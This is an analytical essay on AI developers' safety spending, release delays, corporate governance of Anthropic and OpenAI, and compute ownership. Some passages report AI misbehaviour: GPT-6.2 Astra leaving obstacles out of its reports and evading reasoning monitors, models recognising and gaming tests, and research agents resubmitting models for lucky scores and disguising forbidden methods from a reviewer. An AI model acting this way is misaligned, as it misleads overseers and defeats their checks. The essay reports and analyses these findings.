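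The successor's test results are the best guide to how high OpenAI had set its standard. According to the system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. So the delay seems to have restored safety to roughly its previous level on most measures but only partly fixed the problem of misleading reports. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores are bad news because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

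OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, describes new safety requirements that "slow the pace of model releases". The company now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. GPT-6.1 Astra is so far the clearest example of a release that these standards stopped. Jackson credits OpenAI for stopping it but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

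### Delays that outsiders cannot measure

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had postponed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The delay is weak evidence that Meta gave up much for safety, because it's impossible to say how much it lost without the original release date or an estimate of lost sales. A company that trails the leaders may also lose less by waiting, since fewer customers are expecting its next model.

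Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is easier to assess. The delay is almost half of a three-month lead, though smaller experiments continued and would have recovered some of the lost time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is right, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's September pause.

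Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security work during the delay and began building systems to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, affecting only some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse.

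Theft would hurt Anthropic's shareholders as well as the public, because a thief could run the model without paying to train it. Protecting the weights better is therefore partly an ordinary business investment. The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had many new investors to impress. Its shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

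Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

### What came out in the autumn

The restraint left no obvious gap in the products available. The table combines OpenAI's list of releases with dates from TecAdmin, and leaves out image generators.

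| Date in 2026 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | OpenAI | GPT-6 for ChatGPT users worldwide |
| October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
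| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

OpenAI had also launched three models during its eleven-day pause: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A developer that stops training its strongest models can still sell the ones it has finished.

Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The month was so crowded that the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI chose the date to overshadow the debut. The prices are more revealing. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, and eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic also advertised that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests, which makes the model easier to sell, but that figure does not show whether more harmful requests now get through.

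We cannot judge from these launches whether the slowdown in training worked, because developers trained the models before or during the autumn. If Anthropic's postponed training run delays a product, customers will not notice until 2027.

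## How much firms spend on safety

Lost sales from a delay are hard to estimate. Staff and compute should be easier to measure, but developers have not agreed on what counts as safety work, so their figures are not comparable.

An outsider could measure a developer's safety investment by the share of its staff, compute or research budget that goes to safety, or by the time it spends testing before a release. The result depends on which work counts as safety rather than ordinary product work.

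### One firm, many percentages

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, including 400 researchers, and spends $1 billion a year on compute. Half of that, $500 million, goes to research and training. Adding $200 million for researchers' pay brings its research budget to $700 million. The table adds up the firm's safety work, starting with the narrowest definition. Each percentage includes the rows above it.

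| Work counted as safety | Staff | Compute | Share of staff | Share of compute | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 20 | $5m | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | $15m | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Training the assistant to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 70 | $130m | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| Filters against misuse, and security | 130 | $50m | 25% | 20% | not research |

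The firm could truthfully say that it devotes 0.5 per cent or 30 per cent of its resources to safety, depending on what it counts as safety. Gan assumes that racing firms keep 5 per cent of their compute for safety. That figure falls between the second and third rows, so nobody could check it against a real firm without knowing what that firm counts.

Testing time has the same problem. If safety tests start three weeks before a release but delay it by only one week, the firm can report either figure. Testing time is also a less reliable measure than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so even a long test can miss a dangerous ability.

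A developer may also want regulators to see it as careful and investors to see it as an ordinary business. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how willing it is to pay real costs for safety.

### What the developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) asked nine developers how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety teams. Five replied, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+", all working on immediate product safety, such as filters and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The narrowest definition in the table above would exclude all of them.

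The staff information below comes from the companies' replies, and the grades from the Institute's panel of experts.

| Developer | Safety staff disclosed in the survey | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Names of teams, no number | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Names of two leaders and eight subteams or projects, no number | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | No number | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Names of teams, no number | D+ (1.32) |
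| Z.ai | 10+ | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No reply | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | No reply | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No reply | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No reply | F (0.33) |

We don't know what share of its staff and computing budget Anthropic devotes to safety, but we can estimate what one per cent of each would be. The company had about 5,300 employees in the autumn of 2026, so one per cent is about 53 people. In the first half of that year it spent about $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers, and one per cent of that is about $65 million.

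### How the index grades companies

The Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

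None of the indicators measures spending. Some track things that money can buy, such as tests for dangerous abilities and published safety research. Others cover watermarks, military contracts and protection for whistleblowers.

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+.

The grades also depend on openness, because the Institute relies mainly on public documents and companies' answers to its survey, which it can't verify. One indicator records whether a company answered the survey. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, had answered the previous edition's survey but not this one. Not answering may explain part of the fall, although the review also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The Institute can't assess how much developers invest in protecting their model weights, because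 they rarely disclose it. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

A large safety budget would not guarantee a good grade. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, and reviewers questioned some of the most popular research in that area, including attempts to read a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". The index's grades therefore reflect whether reviewers consider companies' known practices adequate. This is arguably more useful than a budget figure, but it doesn't show how much companies spend.

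The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is breaking down before governments have replaced it. OpenAI's best-known promise to spend a fixed amount on safety was too vague to check, although such promises look harder to get out of than promises to pause.

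### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

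OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all its compute in later years. If the company had secured 100 million chip-hours by then, the promise would be worth 20 million. Spread evenly over four years, that would be 5 million a year. If OpenAI was using a billion chip-hours a year by 2026, the yearly 5 million would be only 0.5 per cent of its compute.

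OpenAI did not have to spread the promised computing power evenly from year to year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more during the quarter, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

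Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. The evidence of a shortage is strong because Leike confirmed it publicly, but the percentages come from unnamed sources or second-hand reports.

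It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. The company told US senators in 2024 that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, and that it was keeping the promise. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If that existing work counts too, OpenAI could meet much of the promise by continuing what it was already doing.

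The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it will deliver most of the compute at the end. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects count and how many chip-hours they have used. The announcement included none of this information. An auditor could check a promise of, say, 10 million chip-hours a year for named projects by reading the usage logs.

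After the team's collapse, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised to test models under development more rigorously, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Fortune (2024) named eight more OpenAI researchers on the safety of future AI who had left by August. In 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it again had several teams doing technical safety research, including work on controlling AI and automating alignment.

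In its survey reply, OpenAI also mentioned an initial $25 billion commitment by its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, to health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. OpenAI did not say in the reply how much would go to each. The Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. Grants to outside researchers don't give OpenAI's own safety researchers more chips, though they may do a lot of good.

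### Safety work that customers pay for

A developer's safety spending can also rise because customers want a better product. Suppose business customers complain that the invented firm's assistant ignores instructions, so the firm spends another $50 million on compute to train it to follow them. If this training counts as safety, the share of compute for the first three kinds of work rises from 15 to 19 per cent. Spending on research into controlling future models stays at $5 million, so its share falls slightly.

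The profit a firm gives up for safety is what it spends on safety minus what it would have spent if it cared only about profit. Nobody can observe the second amount. But a separate figure for safety work that customers would not notice, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, would be a better guide than total safety spending.

### When AI does the research

The superalignment team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the eight researchers Fortune named, later joined Anthropic and helped test a narrower version of the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

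Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and all five agents could learn from the result before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions.

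The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 60 to 90 per cent on a benchmark would close three quarters of the gap. They combined the results so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even a single benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This rule is sensible for a product, but it would exclude a method that made a model much safer and noticeably less capable.

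The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, these methods reduced bad behaviour in tests by Petri, the automated auditor.

#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

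Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85 per cent on deception with 20 per cent for people, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, while the agents' figure comes from their best methods. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The researchers also submitted just one design each and could not test or revise it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some lucky scores are likely.

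An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one person earns in eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the chips used for training and testing, or the work of the people who built the system.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so an independent replication would be valuable.

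#### A test on a commercial model

Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The method used about 2,400 training examples.

This does not mean that Anthropic could replace its usual alignment training with 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 optimized directly for the Petri score, which was an independent check in the main experiment. The comparison also covers only ten faults, and Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others.

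#### What the agents could not do

A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised forbidden methods to get them past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to avoid detection.

Staff numbers are now a weaker measure of how much safety research a developer does. The invented firm could dismiss half of its 20 researchers working on future models and still run more experiments than before. But agents of this kind need a benchmark to improve, and a new or rare fault may not have one. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment much slower and more expensive than one that takes half an hour on one chip. They worry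 that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If the firm dismissed the ten researchers who look for unknown faults, it would run more experiments on the problems it already understood but might miss others.

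## Investors, charters and who can stop a release

A chief executive usually decides how many safety researchers to employ and when a model is ready to sell. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders can normally replace the directors. A company's charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and voting rights, can give someone else the final decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures meant to let people without a financial stake stop a profitable release.

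### What directors owe to shareholders

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit, like the duty of a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. Directors owe it to their company and its shareholders. A director who makes the company rent a warehouse from him at twice the market price has broken this duty.

*The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) identifies *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan decision, as the source of the idea that directors must put shareholders' returns before social aims. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, partly to cut car prices and employ more people. The court ordered him to pay a dividend but let him continue expanding the company. A court in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, took a similar view in 2010. It struck down a takeover defence that the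 directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted to preserve its culture of public service.

Directors have more freedom than these cases suggest, because courts rarely second-guess a decision that a board makes in good faith, on proper information and without a personal interest. An ordinary company could delay a model for three months and defend the delay by pointing to the lawsuits and lost customers that an accident would bring. The law becomes an obstacle when directors admit that shareholders will lose money. Suppose again that a $50 million test would prevent $200 million of harm, of which the firm would bear $30 million. Directors who openly ran the test to spare other people the remaining $170 million would be leaving shareholders $20 million worse off.

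The directors of a public benefit corporation may count the $170 million, because they must weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, as well as shareholders' interests and the stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) quotes, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that this purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

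But a duty to balance lets the board either run the test or skip it, and a Delaware court would accept either choice unless no sensible person could have approved it. The people at risk of harm can't sue to enforce the purpose. In a listed company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue to enforce it. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, they would need about 24,100 shares. A campaigning charity could afford that many, but it would probably lose the case.

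### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share, and two of the classes consist of a single share each.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
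| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Selling more shares to the public does not dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If most of them can't agree, the special share's votes split the same way as the public's. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

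The founders also have ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing. The seven together would cast about 61 per cent of ordinary votes. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent and keep a say over the special share. That founder would lose little personally if a delay lowered the share price, although the charities that received the shares would lose more.

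The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees without a financial stake in the company. In October it had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a think tank on national security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

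The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise and choose directors who share their view. Some descriptions overstate the trust's power. The *Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts*, for example, describes a veto for outside directors over decisions that conflict with the safety mission.

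Outside investors can do little against this arrangement. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that even after the founders' special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace every director at once. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq also exempts Anthropic from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

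### A dispute over three months

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The directors the trust appointed want three more months of tests, while the founders and the other three directors want to sell it now.

If every seat is filled, the board votes four to three for the delay. But one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. With that seat empty, the vote would be three to three. The chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, so if that rule still applies, Dario Amodei could release the model. The trust could reverse the result by finding a suitable director to fill its seat before the release.

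If Amodei ignored an order to wait, the directors could dismiss him, but the trust could not do so itself. The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to keep him in his job, because the special share gives them no power over the directors whom the trust appoints. They could replace only the other three directors, who already agree with them.

To dissolve the trust, the founders would need the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, NPR reports, so any one founder could prevent it. It is less clear who would decide the shareholders' vote. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counted, their unanimous approval would also provide the shareholder majority. On thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders would need the support of employees, whose Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

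Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR he sees the same danger. In a fight over whether to delay a model by a couple of months, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its powers. The employees might instead side with the trustees, particularly if they had seen the test results. In either case, the people who build the model would have more influence than investors over whether the trust survives.

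A listed company usually needs weeks to organise a shareholders' vote, so much of the three-month delay might pass before the founders could end it. A credible threat to remove the directors would work faster, because directors who expected to lose their seats might settle for one month of tests or never ask for three.

The founders' power over the trust is still an improvement in one respect, because investors now need the consent of every founder to terminate the trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate it, according to Fortune (2026). Critics had long complained that investors could overrule the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published, as AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued.

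None of these powers helps if the trust's directors don't know that a model is dangerous. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its two members were the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company, and a former White House official. They depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what the tests found. The independent evaluators Amodei has promised to admit could give them a second opinion, if allowed to speak to directors without going through management.

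Stopping a release is much easier when the founders want to stop it. Amodei can postpone a model, and the trust's directors would have to dismiss him to release it sooner.

### How OpenAI's board won a vote and lost the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had invested far more than anyone else, yet it had no seat on the board.

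On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and no court or shareholders' meeting overruled them. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Five days later, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

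The dispute did not concern a particular release, so it is poor evidence of what happens when a board asks for more tests. Staff might not resign over a three-month delay. But a board that can dismiss the chief executive has little real power if the company's employees and main compute supplier would follow him. Anthropic's trustees face the same difficulty. If five of the seven founders left permanently, the special share would lapse after 90 days and the trust would have fewer opponents, but the company might also have far fewer engineers.

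#### The restructuring of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation appoints and can remove all of the company's directors.

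Under conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, which allows its directors to weigh shareholders' loss against the harm to strangers in the case of the $50 million test.

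The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt a release. If it wanted three more months of tests and Altman objected, a shareholder vote couldn't help him, because shareholders don't choose the committee. He would have to persuade the Foundation's board to change the committee's members, though the attorneys general might object to that.

When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee and sat only on the Foundation's board. Most of the people who could stop a release for the sake of the mission therefore also had to oversee a business that needed revenue.

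#### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued, and the restructuring went ahead that October. A donor usually has little power to enforce a charity's purpose after making a gift. The attorneys general had more success. After talks with them, OpenAI in May 2025 dropped an earlier plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

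The attorneys general can also relax the terms they imposed on OpenAI in the 2025 agreement. A critic quoted by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. That prediction is speculative, but an important difference from Anthropic is that elected officials have a say in whether OpenAI's mission keeps its legal protection.

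### Founder control without a mission

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders can also defy other shareholders, but no charter requires them to use that power to benefit the public. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta in 2025. SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

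If Zuckerberg opposed a proposal at Meta and three quarters of the other votes supported it, it would get about 29 per cent of the total. He can therefore reject investors' demands for either a faster release or a safer one. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject.

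The table compares who could stop a release when the chief executive wants to go ahead.

| Company | Who can stop the release | Who can remove them | Who can enforce a public mission in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the board, where the trust appoints four of seven | The trust, or the founders and voting shareholders if they dissolve it | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
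| OpenAI | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The Foundation's board | Attorneys general, and shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin | Nobody, as it has no such mission |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Nobody, as it has no such mission |
| SpaceX | The board | Musk, the chief executive | Nobody, as it has no such mission |

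At Meta and SpaceX, directors who stopped a release would be defying the controlling shareholder, who can replace them. But Alphabet's founders no longer run it day to day, so they could support a cautious board against the chief executive. xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024.

### The share sale and the pressure of a price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public. The next day it announced a figure of $93.5 billion, which is 15 per cent higher. The difference matches the extra shares banks can usually buy after a listing.

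Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Investors who lost money could only sell their shares, because they could not vote the directors out.

A falling share price still puts pressure on the company. Tallarita expects the shares to react if Anthropic gives up profit for safety, and thinks investors will then have reason to press it. To raise $20 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 241 million new shares. If the price fell by a third, it would have to sell about 361 million, leaving existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The fall would also hurt employees, who hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion and may have a vote on the trust's future.

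OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, so it is not under pressure from a daily share price. In June it filed preliminary papers for a listing, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans. It still has to satisfy the private investors who pay for its compute.

### Whether Anthropic can afford restraint

Before he rang the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. He argued that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances.

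Anthropic has enough money to afford a single delay. Its cash at the end of September and the proceeds of its public and private share sales come to about $249 billion, before fees and later spending. If a three-month delay somehow cost the company all its revenue for a quarter, it would lose $17 billion, or about 7 per cent of that sum. With no revenue, Anthropic could meet its compute commitments for roughly two and a half years, leaving aside wages and other costs. A young company that had to raise money every few months could not wait nearly as long.

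Founder control helps in a similar way, because the founders can let the share price fall without losing their votes. But it helps only if the founders want restraint. In the dispute over three months of tests, the founders want to release the model, and they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes.

According to thezvi, Anthropic said in its October filing that it would admit evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its AI research. A month later it postponed its next training run without waiting for an agreement, so it was willing to do somewhat more than its filing suggested.

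Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Giving the trust more power would do little to satisfy people who object to building the technology at all, but it could reassure those who worry mainly about the company's culture.

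Amodei has answered another critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of decisions that lost Anthropic money or support. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, these include filtering biological questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's own list includes the company's enormous compute deals, its spending on faster AI research and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

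If the founders believe that safety requires being first, they may accept a six-week delay to a release but refuse one that would lose them the lead. Investors could not overrule that judgement, but the trust's directors could, as long as at least one founder or enough voting shareholders refused to help dissolve the trust.

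## Who owns the compute and the wealth

Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. Their influence comes mainly from renting computers to Anthropic and bringing it customers. Voting rights are therefore only one source of power over an AI company.

### Owning, renting, investing and voting

A company that owns compute decides who may use it. A company that rents compute can build an excellent model, but it has to keep paying and may lose the machines when the lease ends. Shares give a claim on profits, and votes give control over directors. Compute, shares and votes often belong to different people. Anthropic's founders, for example, have a majority of the ordinary votes but about an eighth of the shares, and the company owns very little of the compute it uses.

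Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, called TPUs. The other four companies depend mostly on Nvidia. These estimates leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that they sometimes attribute machines to a technology company when outside investors own part of them.

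The largest owners of compute are still adding capacity. By the Financial Times' count after first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77 per cent from a year earlier. That total is about 21 times Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These figures include spending on things other than AI chips, such as Amazon's warehouses.

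The ranking of companies by the compute they use is quite different. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in millions of H100-equivalents. This unit compares each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s.

| Developer | Compute used | Likely range | Main owners of the machines |
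|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

Epoch AI judges that these developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta also need AI compute to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and cloud companies rent it to thousands of other businesses. If a race between developers became urgent, Google could move machines from those jobs to training its models, but Anthropic would have to find a company with spare machines to rent.

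### Why the market concentrates

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition between developers, but also strong economies of scale that could leave fewer of them in future. Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays once, whether the model serves a thousand customers or a billion.

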